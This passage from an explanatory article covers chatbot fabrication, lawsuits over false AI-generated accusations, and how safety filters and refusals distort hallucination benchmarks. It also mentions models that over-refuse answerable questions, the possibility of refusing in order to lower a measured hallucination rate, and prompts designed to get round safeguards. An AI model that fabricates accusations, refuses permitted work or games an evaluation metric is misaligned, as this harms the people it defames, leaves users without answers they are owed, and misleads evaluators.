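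She also described the episode as part of a pattern of bias against conservatives. One question about one senator can't establish such a pattern, especially a leading question like those that make models invent film scenes. Testing for bias would require asking the same question about many politicians of both parties, matched for how well known they are.

### What the courts encourage

The best-known American case still in progress is that of Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist. He sued Google for $15 million on 22 October 2025, according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*. A Google spokesperson said that most of his claims concerned hallucinations in Bard, an earlier chatbot, which the company had "addressed in 2023". Yet the 22 statements he is suing over all date from August to October 2025. They include accusations of rape, a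 criminal record and an ex-wife, all invented.

On 24 July 2026, Judge Adams (2026) refused Google's request to dismiss *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*. She has not found Google liable. At this stage, a Delaware court takes the plaintiff's allegations as true and asks only whether he could conceivably win.

Because both sides treat Starbuck as a public figure, he will have to prove "actual malice", meaning that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly ignored whether they were. He alleges that he complained publicly in December 2023 and February 2024, and that Google's legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 statements. Adams held that such warnings could help to prove malice if the right people at Google received them and did nothing.

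Google cited Walters's case against OpenAI, which Walters lost in Georgia in May 2025. Adams answered that the Georgia court had ruled after the two sides exchanged evidence, some of which showed that OpenAI had warned users about errors. Walters had also offered no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known the reply would probably be false. In Starbuck's case, the court has not yet seen what warnings Google displayed.

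The two cases suggest that a general warning may protect a company until someone complains about a particular false story, and that ignoring the complaint is riskier. Once it receives a complaint, the company can correct the answer, block the subject or withdraw the product. Blocking is usually the fastest option and the easiest to prove.

One of Starbuck's allegations should make testers wary of a chatbot's claims about itself. He says Google's AI admitted showing falsehoods about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he was asking the court to believe a system he accuses of constantly making things up. Adams let the figure stand for now because she could not rule it out. Outside court, there is little reason to believe it, since a chatbot can invent a figure about its own audience as easily as it can invent a criminal conviction.

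German courts have gone further. On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich issued an injunction against Google over two AI Overviews about a publishing house and its subsidiary (LG München I, 2026). The overviews had accused the publishers of running subscription traps and hiding behind changing names. Google's system had confused the publishers with other companies, and the first source it linked to, a law firm's article, did not mention the publishers.

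In Germany, search engines usually have some protection from liability for what they find on other people's websites. The Munich judges decided that this protection did not cover the overviews, because they were Google's own statements. Google's AI had put the material in its own words and order, and had made claims that none of the linked pages contained. Google argued that users could follow the links and check. The judges replied that an overview is complete in itself and gives readers no reason to look further, and that the person who makes a statement is not excused just because others can disprove it.

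They also worried that if Google only had to act on obvious violations, victims of false claims that took some work to disprove would have nobody to hold responsible. The publishers, for example, could not sue the linked websites, which had never made the accusations.

The case also shows that a company may get little credit for correcting false output. By the time of the judgment, searches produced different overviews, including text that warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firm. The judges still saw a risk of repetition because Google had not signed an undertaking backed by a penalty and could not rule out that the old claims would return. Each breach of the injunction can cost Google up to €250,000. A company that can't guarantee what its model will write therefore has an obvious incentive to show no overview for a name like the publisher's.

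The burden of proof adds to that incentive. Google had to prove that claims seriously damaging a company's reputation were true, and anonymous customer reviews were not enough. The publishers lost on a milder claim, that they worked with a debt collector, because they had to prove it was false and did not. Security Management reports that Google says it will appeal.

In autumn 2026 a court in Aachen dealt with a similar case of mistaken identity. A doctor's colleague had searched for the doctor's name together with the German word for release from duties. Google's AI Mode, which writes full answers to searches, attributed another former professor's criminal conviction and employment disputes to the doctor. According to Pfitzer (2026), in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*, the doctor complained the same day, and Google told him it would take no action. A lawyer's letter in September also failed,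 so he went to court and won an injunction.

Google's system had merged two men, and the complaint explained how, so correcting the error would not have required changing any rule about discussing doctors. The Aachen order makes ignoring such a complaint more expensive, which encourages companies to read complaints properly. However, blocking the doctor's name would also satisfy the order.

Businesses that put a chatbot on their own website face the same choice. On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ordered a cosmetic surgery clinic to stop its chatbot from giving the clinic's two doctors specialist titles they did not hold. The clinic can still appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026). The clinic knows its doctors' qualifications, so it could easily correct the answer. It could also limit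 the chatbot to booking appointments, but then patients could not find out what else it gets wrong.

An order can also be narrow. In September 2025 a Hamburg court barred xAI from spreading its chatbot Grok's false claim that taxpayers fund Campact, a campaigning organization. According to heise online's *LG Hamburg*, xAI must make sure Grok does not repeat the claim. The order does not restrict Grok's other answers about Campact.

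A Berlin court rejected trademark claims over AI answers about perfumes that imitate famous brands, according to kanzlei.biz's *LG Berlin II*. The court also rejected unfair-competition claims because Google and the company suing it were not competitors. The German rulings therefore give AI companies much more reason to suppress false accusations than to suppress unwelcome product comparisons.

### The case for refusing

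When a chatbot falsely accuses someone, that person has almost no control over the accusation. Hood could not edit ChatGPT, and he had no list of the people who had read that he was a criminal. Starbuck says a woman asked him whether the assault allegations she had seen in a Google AI tool were true, and that he fears someone who believes such stories might attack his family. The Aachen doctor found out only because a colleague happened to search for him. Patients or a future employer could have read the same answer and never mentioned it.

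Defamation law also protects these people's reputations, and in the EU the GDPR lets them ask companies to correct or erase inaccurate personal data. (The Munich court did not apply the GDPR, but only because the claimants were companies.) If a company can block a false statement but not correct it, as in noyb's complaint about a date of birth, a block clearly leaves the injured person better off.

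The public's interest in easy tests does not outweigh the harm to real people whom a chatbot falsely accuses of crimes. They could lose their jobs because of a test they never agreed to take part in, while everyone else benefits from the results. Testers can learn a great deal about fabrication without that risk by asking about invented proverbs, obscure footbridges and film scenes that don't exist.

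Techdirt objects that responsibility should lie with users. It argues that a language model is a tool, that its users should know it makes mistakes, and that anyone who publishes its output without checking should answer for the damage. This argument is persuasive for journalists and lawyers, who have a professional duty to check. It is less persuasive for a patient who reads that a surgeon has a conviction and quietly books a different surgeon. The patient has published nothing, and the first surgeon will never know whom to blame.

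None of these cases offers evidence that a company blocked answers to hide how often its model fabricates, though a refusal can hide fabrication from testers without anyone intending it. Most of the blocks with a known history followed a complaint or a lawsuit, and the wish to protect people or avoid liability is enough to explain them. Blackburn does accuse Google of neglect, saying it ignored the problem until it needed to protect its reputation.

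Some blocks protect people badly. ChatGPT's name filter kept a false story about Turley from appearing in the ChatGPT app, but the API could still supply it to any product built on the same model.

### What a narrower remedy would have to do

A narrower remedy would block the false claim without blocking the person's name. Ars Technica describes OpenAI's agreement with Hood as covering false statements, but the filter users encountered blocked his name. The Munich injunction is closer to what a filter should do. It lists eight statements that Google may not make about the publishing house and seven about its subsidiary, so Google could still show an overview of the books they sell.

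Such a filter would have to recognize meaning, because matching exact phrases would have missed most of the accusations the Munich publishers saw. They saw one set on 20 January, a differently worded set on 26 January and another similar text on 10 February, after they had complained. The filter would also have to distinguish people with the same name, using details such as profession or home town, or it would repeat the David Mayer problem on a smaller scale.

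For answers based on web searches, the Munich judges suggested comparing the overview with the pages it relies on. Software could check whether a linked page makes the same serious accusation about the same person or company. This would have caught the claim about the publishers and might have caught the Aachen mix-up. For answers from memory, a developer could require the model to find a source before it repeats an accusation, but let it describe someone's career without one. Software that tried to open Gemma's links would have shown that the articles did not exist.

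This safeguard would let through any falsehood that a real website has published, and it could suppress true accusations against powerful people when few sources report them. It would also leave ordinary biographical errors visible, such as a wrong year for a doctorate. Those errors help testers because they reveal fabrication while doing much less damage than an invented crime.

Companies would also need to check that a fix works. After a complaint, they could ask the question in many ways, in every product that uses the model, and count how often the false claim returns. If it were absent from about 300 independent replies, they could conclude that it appears less than roughly 1% of the time. They should share the result with the person who complained, because a changed answer on one day is weak evidence that the fix worked.

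Extending the fix to the API would protect people better than filtering the app alone, but it would also remove outsiders' remaining way to see what the model made up about Turley. A filter on specific claims would limit testing less, because researchers could still ask about everything else. The developer of a downloadable model such as Gemma can fix only the versions it still controls, so copies already on other people's computers will keep producing the same answers.

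## Sorting and counting the non-answers

After asking the questions and looking into the refusals, a tester must label each reply and count the labels. These choices can greatly affect the score. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes how the testing company Vals AI scored Claude Fable 5 in 2026 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Anthropic's safety filters blocked many of the questions. When an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the blocked questions instead, Fable 5 came second with 93.18%. When Vals AI counted every refusal as a failure, Fable 5 came 94th with 55.56%.

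### Error, canned or generated

Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, a study of how 14 models describe political figures, sort refusals by their form:

| Form | What happens | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error refusal | The app or API returns an error instead of a reply | No valid output arrives, because of a moderation error | "Blocked for safety reasons" |
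| Canned refusal | A preset message appears | The exact text turns up in at least n replies | "Let's talk about something else!" |
| Generated refusal | The model writes its own refusal | A judging model labels the reply a refusal, and the text turns up fewer than n times | "I do not have access to actual data on people" |

To find generated refusals, the researchers gave a judging model each reply along with the person's Wikipedia page. The model classified the reply as broadly matching the page, not matching it, or refusing to answer. The researchers counted replies that did not match as fabrications, not refusals, because a company is unlikely to steer its model into making things up.

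Noels and colleagues assume that error and canned refusals come from filters, and that generated refusals come from the model's training. A model that generates a refusal may answer on the next attempt, so a tester should decide in advance how many times to ask, and count every reply. Someone who keeps asking until the model answers, and records only that answer, will undercount the refusals.

The exact-text test is easy to apply, but it can misclassify both generated and preset replies. A careful model might answer "I don't know." to 30 questions, and those identical honest replies would look canned. Testers can catch this error by reading the short replies themselves. A preset message that inserts the person's name would look generated because its text changes, but testers can replace names with a blank before comparing. In a set of ten questions, a stock notice may appear only once, in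 which case the exact-text test can't detect it.

Errors also need rechecking, because servers fail for reasons unrelated to moderation. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the testing company Artificial Analysis retries a failed question up to 30 times, and its staff manually review any question that fails every time. A lay tester can get most of the benefit by trying again an hour later.

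### May not say, or does not know

Noels and colleagues' example of a generated refusal could be a policy refusal or an abstention. A model that claims to have no "actual data on people" may know nothing about the person in question, or it may have been trained to avoid discussing individuals. The distinction matters a lot to someone looking for fabrication, but less in a study of censorship, particularly one that uses the word without requiring intent.

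Each non-answer therefore needs another label for its reason: policy refusal, abstention or unclear. A notice that mentions safety, privacy or copyright would be good evidence of a policy refusal, as would the same refusal for a real person and an invented one. A reply of "I don't know" would be good evidence of an abstention if no plausible rule covers the subject and the chatbot readily answers the same question about a famous example. For instance, it might not give the year a footbridge opened but readily give the year for a famous bridge. This comparison works less well for birthdays, because a privacy rule may make an exception for famous people.

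Some APIs give the reason for a non-answer directly. Anthropic's API returns "refusal" both when the model itself refuses and when a classifier, a filter that screens requests, blocks the request. A separate category field shows which classifier blocked it. UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, part of the manual for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software Inspect, gives "cyber" and "bio" as examples of categories and notes that the field can be empty. If the field is filled in, the reply is a policy refusal, but an empty field doesn't show whether it is one. The field will probably help little with questions about birthdays or song lyrics, since none of the categories in the manual concerns privacy or copyright.

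Testing software can lose this information. By default, Inspect scores a refusal like any other reply, so the refusal typically gets zero, the same as a genuine failure. Testers can switch on an option that records each refusal as an error, along with the refusal's category. They also need to set Inspect to continue after errors, or the first refusal will end the test.

Information also disappears when a company passes blocked questions to another model. Anthropic's API has an optional fallback that does this, and when the second model answers, the API no longer reports why the question was blocked. In Anthropic's own apps, the switch to Opus 4.8 happened automatically. The programming tool Claude Code, one of these apps, recorded the switch in a separate log rather than in the answer. A tester who overlooked the log would have counted Opus 4.8's answers, right and wrong, as Fable 5's. It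 is best to turn the fallback off when counting refusals or, if that is impossible, to label the second model's answers separately.

Outsiders can't reliably classify some replies, however carefully they read them:

- **"I have no information about that person."** This may be true, or it may be a phrase the model learned as a polite way of protecting privacy.
- **A refusal where both reasons apply.** If a rule forbids giving Kalai's birthday and the model doesn't know it either, the reply is a policy refusal, because the rule would have blocked it anyway.
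- **An empty reply.** A filter may have removed the text, or the model may have produced none.
- **A hedged guess.** One model, asked who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy, replied that it was not aware of the answer but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. (It was Ginet.)
- **An answer with something missing.** A biography without a date of birth is still an answer, but the model may have left the date out because of a rule.

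The fake barns reply comes from the grading instructions for AA-Omniscience, a benchmark discussed below. Graders must mark it as not attempted. That seems fair, since the model presented its answer as a guess, but a stricter tester could count Goldman as a wrong answer. Noels and colleagues use the term "soft censorship" for gaps in an answer that look deliberate, and detect them by checking which facts most other models mention. A lay tester can't practically do that for an obscure person.

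It helps to have two people label the replies separately and to publish how many they disagree on. If they disagree on half of the non-answers, readers should not trust the split much.

### Four ways to count

Let c be the number of right answers, p the partly right ones, i the wrong ones, a the abstentions and r the policy refusals, and let N be the total. Two simple measures of fabrication are:

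wrong/all = i/N

wrong/attempted = i/(c + p + i)

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced two others. Their benchmark, run by Artificial Analysis, originally had 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, science, software and the humanities. Models answer from memory, and the instructions tell them that admitting ignorance is better than getting the answer wrong. With policy refusals written out separately, the two measures are:

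hallucination rate = i/(p + i + a + r)

index = 100 × (c − i)/N

The published formulas do not include r. A single grade, "not attempted", covers refusals, empty replies and "I don't know", so a policy refusal counts as an abstention.

Wrong/all shows how many false answers a user would get per hundred questions. It counts every kind of non-answer as not wrong, so a chatbot that refuses everything scores a perfect 0%.

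Wrong/attempted, the share of attempted answers that are wrong, leaves out non-answers. A chatbot can improve its score by answering only when it is likely to be right, but not by refusing questions at random. However, a chatbot that answers one easy question correctly and refuses the other 199 scores 0%, so the number of attempts has to appear beside the percentage.

The AA-Omniscience hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answered wrongly, out of those it failed to get right. A model can lower its rate by admitting ignorance. Like wrong/all, the rate is 0% for a chatbot that refuses everything.

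The index adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives nothing for a non-answer. If a model has a probability q of being right, its expected score for answering is q − (1 − q), which is above zero when q is above one half. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that refused every question would have scored 0 and ranked fourth of the 36 they tested. No real model came close to refusing everything, though the most reluctant one attempted only 42% of the questions and the next 65%.

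They suggest a penalty of half a point for each wrong answer as a possible remedy. A model that answered everything and got half right would then score 25 instead of 0, while a model that answered nothing would still score 0. The drawback is that answering would raise the expected score whenever q was above one third, so models could guess more often without being penalized overall.

Readers can convert one measure into another. Everything that is not a right answer belongs in the denominator of the hallucination rate, so:

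wrong/all = (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate

Here accuracy is c/N. In the original results, GPT-5 at its high setting had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, while Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%, about a third of GPT-5's. By the formula, GPT-5 answered about 49% of all questions wrongly and Haiku 22%, which is still a large gap. But if partly right answers were rare, GPT-5 was wrong on about 56% of the questions it attempted and Haiku on about 58%. Haiku gave fewer wrong answers because it answered fewer questions, and a user had no more reason to believe its answers than GPT-5's.

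### What a filter does to 200 questions

Suppose a tester asks 200 questions. The model gets 80 right and 100 wrong, and abstains on 20. The company then adds a filter that blocks 70% of the replies in each group, whatever they contain.

| | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 80 | 24 |
| Wrong | 100 | 30 |
| Abstentions | 20 | 6 |
| Policy refusals | 0 | 140 |
| Wrong/all | 50% | 15% |
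| Wrong/attempted | 56% | 56% |
| AA-style hallucination rate | 83% | 17% |
| AA-style index | −10 | −3 |

The weights are the same in both columns, so the model is just as prone to fabricate as before. Yet wrong/all falls by more than two-thirds, and the AA-style rate falls from 100/120 to 30/176. Only wrong/attempted stays the same. Accuracy drops from 40% to 12%, so anyone who also checks accuracy will notice a change, though they may conclude that the model has lost knowledge.

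The filter makes the wrong/attempted rate less certain because it leaves fewer attempted answers. If the questions are a random sample, the 95% margin of error around 56% is about 7 percentage points with 180 attempted answers and about 13 with 54.

### How much the refusals could hide

A tester who sees only the filtered results knows that 30 answers were wrong and that 140 questions produced nothing. To find the possible range without the filter, the tester can consider the two extremes. If the model would have made no errors on the blocked questions, the wrong share is 30/200, or 15%. If it would have got all 140 wrong, the share is 170/200, or 85%. In general:

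i/N ≤ wrong share without refusals ≤ (i + r)/N

Statisticians call these worst-case bounds, because they assume nothing about the missing answers. The gap between them is r/N, the share of questions refused, so the refusal count is enough to judge how informative a result is. If the model refuses 70% of the questions, the range is 70 points wide and we learn almost nothing from the test about the model as a whole, but if it refuses 5%, the range is only 5 points wide and the refusals hardly matter.

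Unclear non-answers widen the range. If the tester couldn't tell the six abstentions from policy refusals, the upper bound would rise to 176/200, or 88%.

The other measures have bounds too. Wrong/attempted could be anywhere from about 15% to 88%, and the AA-style hallucination rate from 17% to 97%. The AA-style rate with the filter was also 17%, equal to the lower bound, because scoring refusals as abstentions makes the most favorable assumption, that the model would have said "I don't know" to every blocked question.

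These bounds describe the 200 questions in the test. Any claim about other questions has the usual sampling error on top.

A tester who knows something about the blocked questions can narrow the range. If the model gets between 40% and 70% of similar questions wrong, the tester might assume the same error rate for the 140 refused questions. The overall share of wrong answers would then be between 43% and 64%. This is much more useful than 15% to 85%, but it depends on the questions being similar, so the tester has to state that assumption next to the result.

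### When refusals are not random

The share of attempted answers that were wrong stayed at 56% because the filter blocked right answers, wrong answers and abstentions at the same rate. Most real filters block by subject instead. Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of questions on biology and cybersecurity, so the remaining answers came mostly from other fields.

Suppose the 140 blocked questions were about little-known people and the other 60 were about bridges and buildings. If the model would have invented something about 126 of those people and abstained on 14, its wrong share on the full test would be 78%. If it would instead have been right about all 126, its wrong share would be 15%. In both cases, a tester would see the same 24 right answers, 30 wrong answers and 6 abstentions, and would calculate the same 56%.

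The simplest precaution is to report results by subject. A tester can then say that the model got 56% of its answers about bridges and buildings wrong, that it refused every question about people, and that the test therefore gives no error rate for people. A combined rate would hide this.

Some filters depend on whether the answer is right. A copyright filter might compare each reply with a database of real lyrics and block the ones that match. Such a filter stops accurate lyrics and lets invented ones through. If all 200 questions were about songs and the filter blocked 56 of the 80 right answers and nothing else, the tester would see 24 right answers, 56 refusals, and the same 100 wrong answers and 20 abstentions as without the filter. Wrong/attempted would rise from 56% to 81%, making the model look worse than it is. The AA-style rate would fall from 83% to 57%, making it look better.

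The AA-style rate falls here because its denominator includes refusals but not right answers. A company could lower the rate by making its model refuse questions it would otherwise answer correctly. There is no sign that any company does this on purpose, and it would be a foolish strategy, since accuracy and the index would both fall.

A filter can also catch mostly false statements. Software that checks whether cited links exist might do this. If it blocked 90 of the 100 wrong answers and 8 of the 80 right ones, wrong/attempted would fall to 12%. This would be an improvement for users of the app, even though the underlying model would still generate the same wrong answers.

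### What published benchmarks count

Kalai and colleagues took their comparison of o4-mini with a newer model from OpenAI's results on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last three rows here follow from OpenAI's figures:

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No specific answer | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong (wrong/all) | 26% | 75% |
| Wrong/attempted | 54% | 76% |
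| AA-style hallucination rate | 33% | 99% |
| AA-style index | −4 | −51 |

The newer model is better than o4-mini on every measure except accuracy, but the size of the improvement depends on the measure. It fabricates a third as often by the AA-style rate. Its wrong/attempted rate is only 22 points lower, and more than half of the answers it gave were still wrong.

OpenAI labels the top row "abstention rate" and defines it as giving no specific answer, which would include a policy refusal. SimpleQA asks about dates, names and places, so most of the 52% are probably abstentions rather than policy refusals, but the table doesn't separate the two.

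HalluLens, a benchmark that Bang and colleagues published in 2025, takes the opposite approach and treats non-answers to answerable questions as a fault. As mentioned earlier, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct wrongly refused 56.77% of these questions, so it could not have got more than about 43% right. The same model did well on AA-Omniscience, where Jackson and colleagues found that it scored higher on the index than several models with more general ability. The two benchmarks use different questions, but they also score refusals differently. Neither result shows how many of Llama's refusals came from a rule and how many from ignorance.

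Artificial Analysis released a new version of its benchmark in October 2026, with 3,000 questions. It removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, added new ones and corrected others, so scores from the two versions are not comparable. The index is now called the net score. In the current results on *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. The difference between the two is the share of questions it answered wrongly, about 12%. The model failed to get about 21% of the questions right, and on a little over half of those it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining.

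The ranking by hallucination rate is quite different. Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, tie for first at 4%, and LFM3-1.7B is third at 8%. Going by its name, LFM3-1.7B has only 1.7 billion weights, which is tiny by current standards. A model that small can't answer many of the questions correctly, so it must be declining most of them to get such a low rate.

The 4.2% that Voss reported for Gemini 4 Carbon is very likely this rate. If so, it means that the model gave a wrong answer to 4.2% of the questions it failed to get right, not that 4.2% of its answers were false. With an accuracy of at least 45%, it would have been wrong on at most 2.3% of all questions.

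An unchanged index can also hide a change in behaviour. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September, using the older version, that Claude Fable 5.1 was more accurate than Fable 5 (67.2%, up from 65.4%) but had a higher hallucination rate (72.6%, up from 63.6%) because it attempted more questions. The index stayed level. By the conversion formula, the newer model gave about 18 more right answers per thousand questions and about 18 more wrong ones, which rose from about 220 to 238. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much a wrong answer harms the user.

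None of these benchmarks separates policy refusals from abstentions in its published totals, and AA-Omniscience's grading instructions put them in the same category. This is defensible because most non-answers are probably abstentions. Questions about tax law or programming rarely touch on privacy or copyright, and the instructions explicitly invite models to admit ignorance. Artificial Analysis also calls the effect of questions that every API blocks "not material".

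Safety filters are the main exception. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported at the launch of Claude Fable 5 in June that 9% of AA-Omniscience questions had gone to Opus 4.8 instead, and it counted those answers in Fable 5's score. This is a sensible way to measure what a customer gets, but it is less helpful for finding out what Fable 5 makes up, because some of the answers it counts are from Opus 4.8. Fable 5.2 also currently ranks first with the fallback switched on, and the results do not give the share of questions another model answered.

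Outsiders could do part of the sorting. Artificial Analysis publishes a set of the new questions, and the average score across 86 models differed by only 0.2 points between the public set and the private questions. A researcher could run the public set with the fallback off, pick out the replies that count as not attempted, and label them by reason.

### When abstaining earns credit

Defenders of low hallucination rates can fairly reply that a model deserves credit for declining to guess. Kalai and colleagues propose giving partial credit when a model expresses uncertainty appropriately. They also argue that a small model may more easily know its limits. A model that knows no Māori can decline a question in Māori without having to judge how confident to be, as a model that knows a little must. LFM3-1.7B's 8% could therefore reflect honesty about how little it knows.

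A model earns credit for abstaining "appropriately", which means mainly on questions it would have got wrong. Suppose that, instead of adding a filter, the company in the example trains the model to recognize what it doesn't know. The model now abstains on 70 of the 100 questions it used to get wrong and on only 10 of the 80 it used to get right.

| | Random filter | Careful model |
|---|---|---|
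| Right | 24 | 70 |
| Wrong | 30 | 30 |
| Abstentions | 6 | 100 |
| Policy refusals | 140 | 0 |
| Wrong/all | 15% | 15% |
| Wrong/attempted | 56% | 30% |
| AA-style hallucination rate | 17% | 23% |
| AA-style index | −3 | +20 |

The filter and the careful model each prevent 70 wrong answers, but the filter loses 56 right answers and the careful model only 10, so the careful model is clearly better. Wrong/all is the same for both, and the filter scores better on the AA-style hallucination rate. The careful model scores better on wrong/attempted and the index.

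This suggests testing how well a model chooses which questions to skip by comparing its results with those of skipping at random. In OpenAI's table, o4-mini attempted 99% of the questions and got 24% right. If it had skipped questions at random until it attempted only 48%, like gpt-5-thinking-mini, it would have got about 12% right. gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right, so it seems to have been good at choosing which questions to skip, though the comparison between the two models is rough because their knowledge differs.

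The comparison requires knowing how the model does when it answers more freely. A tester can sometimes find out by adding "give your best guess" to the prompt. This may work on an abstention, but it will rarely work on a policy refusal, so the tester usually can't check whether the model would have answered the refused question wrongly.

The random filter kept 70 false statements from users, and if those statements accused people of crimes, blocking them may well be worth losing 56 correct answers. A company can reasonably present this as protection, but not as evidence that the model fabricates less, because the filter would have blocked replies to the same questions even if the model had answered them all correctly.

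### What to report

Percentages are hard to interpret without the counts behind them. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, found that OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate as 4.2% in its 3 September announcement, later changed it to 2%, and had changed it back by the following evening. The rate for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the model version, the surrounding software and the particular run.

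That is plausible, but readers couldn't judge it. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that the technical document for Astra contained barely any details of the hallucination test and did not give the number of items. The difference between 2% and about 4% could be a single answer on a 50-question test, but on a 5,000-question test it would be more than 100 answers, which chance alone would be unlikely to explain. The evaluation researcher Vincent Sunn Chen was not surprised by late changes to scores, but he would like companies to state what has changed in a test whenever they revise a result.

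A lay tester can meet a higher standard with one small table. Here it is for the filtered example, assuming that the filter shows the same stock notice each time and that the tester could tell the abstentions apart:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model, version and date | Name as shown in the app or API, with the dates of the test |
| Settings | App or API; web search off; fallback off; one attempt per question |
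| Questions asked (N) | 200, listed by subject |
| Right (c) | 24 |
| Partly right (p) | 0 |
| Wrong (i) | 30 |
| Abstentions (a) | 6 |
| Policy refusals (r) | 140 (error 0, canned 140, generated 0) |
| Unclear non-answers | 0 |
| Answers from another model | 0 |
| Wrong/all | 30/200 = 15% |
| Wrong/attempted | 30/54 = 56% |
| Possible wrong share without refusals | 15% to 85% |

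## Testing whether fabrication has stopped or is only out of sight

In the filtered example, the model's error rate could be anywhere from 15% to 85%, because nobody knows how it would have answered the 140 refused questions. A tester can narrow that range by asking similar questions that the filter allows. If the model makes up answers to those, it would probably have made up answers to the refused questions too.

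### The nearby-question test

Suppose a chatbot refuses to give the birthdays of private individuals. Plenty of other dates are just as obscure and hard to guess without touching anyone's privacy, such as the year a village footbridge opened or the birth year of a nineteenth-century mayor whose gravestone the tester has photographed. The test goes like this:

1. Note what kind of answer the refused question needs (here, a date) and how obscure the subject is.
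2. Choose at least 20 permitted questions that match on both points, cover more than one subject and have answers the tester knows.
3. Add a few easy questions of the same form, such as the year the Golden Gate Bridge opened.
4. Ask each question five times, with web search off and a new chat each time.
5. Label every reply as right, wrong or a non-answer.

The tester does not pursue the refused question. Rewording it to get past the rule would be a different test and could expose the people the rule protects.

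New chats matter because a follow-up in the same chat is not an independent attempt. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), digital literacy expert Mike Caulfield recommends telling a chatbot to look at the evidence again because the second answer is usually better.

| Replies to the nearby questions | What they suggest about the refused question |
|---|---|
| Different dates on different attempts | The model guesses, and would probably guess here too |
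| The same wrong date every time | The model has a fixed false answer, which only someone who knows the truth can catch |
| "I don't know" to the obscure questions, right answers to the easy ones | The model abstains when it should, so the refusal probably hides little |
| "I don't know" to everything | The model is overcautious, or a broader rule applies |
| Right answers to nearly everything | The questions were too easy to show anything |

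Asking a model the same question five times is enough to expose most guessing. If it gives its most common wrong date 60% of the time, all five replies will give that date in only about 8% of cases. If it gives that date 90% of the time, all five will match in 59% of cases, so matching replies are weak evidence that an answer is true.

The test is more informative if the tester also ran it before the company introduced the refusal. If the model invented answers to 24 of 40 nearby questions then and invents answers to 22 now, it seems to fabricate about as often as before. If it now invents only eight, something in the model or its instructions has probably changed. With 40 questions each time, the margin of error on the difference is about 20 percentage points, so chance could easily explain a drop from 24 to 22 but is unlikely to explain a drop to eight.

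The main weakness is that nearby questions may differ from the refused one in a way that matters. If a developer trained a model to be careful about people but not about bridges, the footbridge test would make the model look worse than it is. Asking about long-dead people as well as bridges helps, because a large gap between the results for the two groups would reveal the problem.

### The spouse tests

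Reporters ran an informal version of this test in early 2025. *If You Ask AI Who You're Married To*, by the Futurism writer Noor Al-Sibai, describes the answers that Ben Fritz, the *Wall Street Journal*'s AI editor, got from various models, which named his wife as a tennis influencer, a woman from Iowa or a writer he had never met. Al-Sibai, who was unmarried, then asked Gemini about herself. It named her husband as Ahmad Durak Sibai, apparently a Syrian painter born in 1935 who died in the 1980s.

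She then asked Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude about other people. ChatGPT repeatedly said that the author Rax King was married to "Levon Honkers", a joke from King's own Twitter display name, and on the third attempt it added that Honkers had turned 44 the previous November. When King herself asked Gemini, it said she was single, though she often mentions her husband online. Claude generally declined to guess.

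Gemini and ChatGPT also sometimes refused to answer these questions on privacy grounds. A tester who got a refusal would not have learned that other attempts produced invented husbands.

Joe Wilkins, a Futurism contributor, is the most useful case. Both chatbots refused to name a spouse for him, but ChatGPT wrote a biography in which he was a professor with two children, a memoir and several poetry collections. None of this was true of him. ChatGPT's refusal to name a spouse therefore did not indicate that its other claims about him would be accurate.

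However, ChatGPT may not have invented the whole biography. An American poet called Joe Wilkins teaches at a university and has published a memoir and several collections, so the biography may have described the wrong man. It is just as false about the contributor either way, but for a tester, confusing two real people is a different fault from inventing a career. Looking up the name would have helped to tell which had happened.

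The spouse tests don't measure how often any of this happens. Al-Sibai did not count her attempts, and the question is leading. Okemwa, in *AI gone wild*, tried and failed to reproduce the results at Windows Central. ChatGPT said there was no public indication of his marital status, which is a proper abstention, while Copilot seemed to blend him with other people of the same name.

### What happened when chatbots stopped declining

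Between August 2024 and August 2025, the leading chatbots stopped declining questions about the news, creating an unplanned experiment in what they say when they don't refuse. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, recorded the results in its regular audits, which test about ten chatbots on false claims spreading that month. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) describes the three kinds of prompts used: neutral questions, questions that assume the claim is true, and malicious prompts that try to get around a model's safeguards.

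NewsGuard's *August 2024 -- AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2024) reports that the chatbots repeated the false claim in 18% of replies, debunked it in 51% and gave no answer in 31%. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that a year later, non-answers had fallen to 0% and false replies had risen to 35%.

Part of that near-doubling comes from the chatbots answering more prompts, which gave them more chances to be wrong. Among the prompts they answered, the false share rose from 26% (18/69) to 35%. The worst-case bounds for August 2024 are 18% and 49%, and the 2025 figure falls near the middle of that range.

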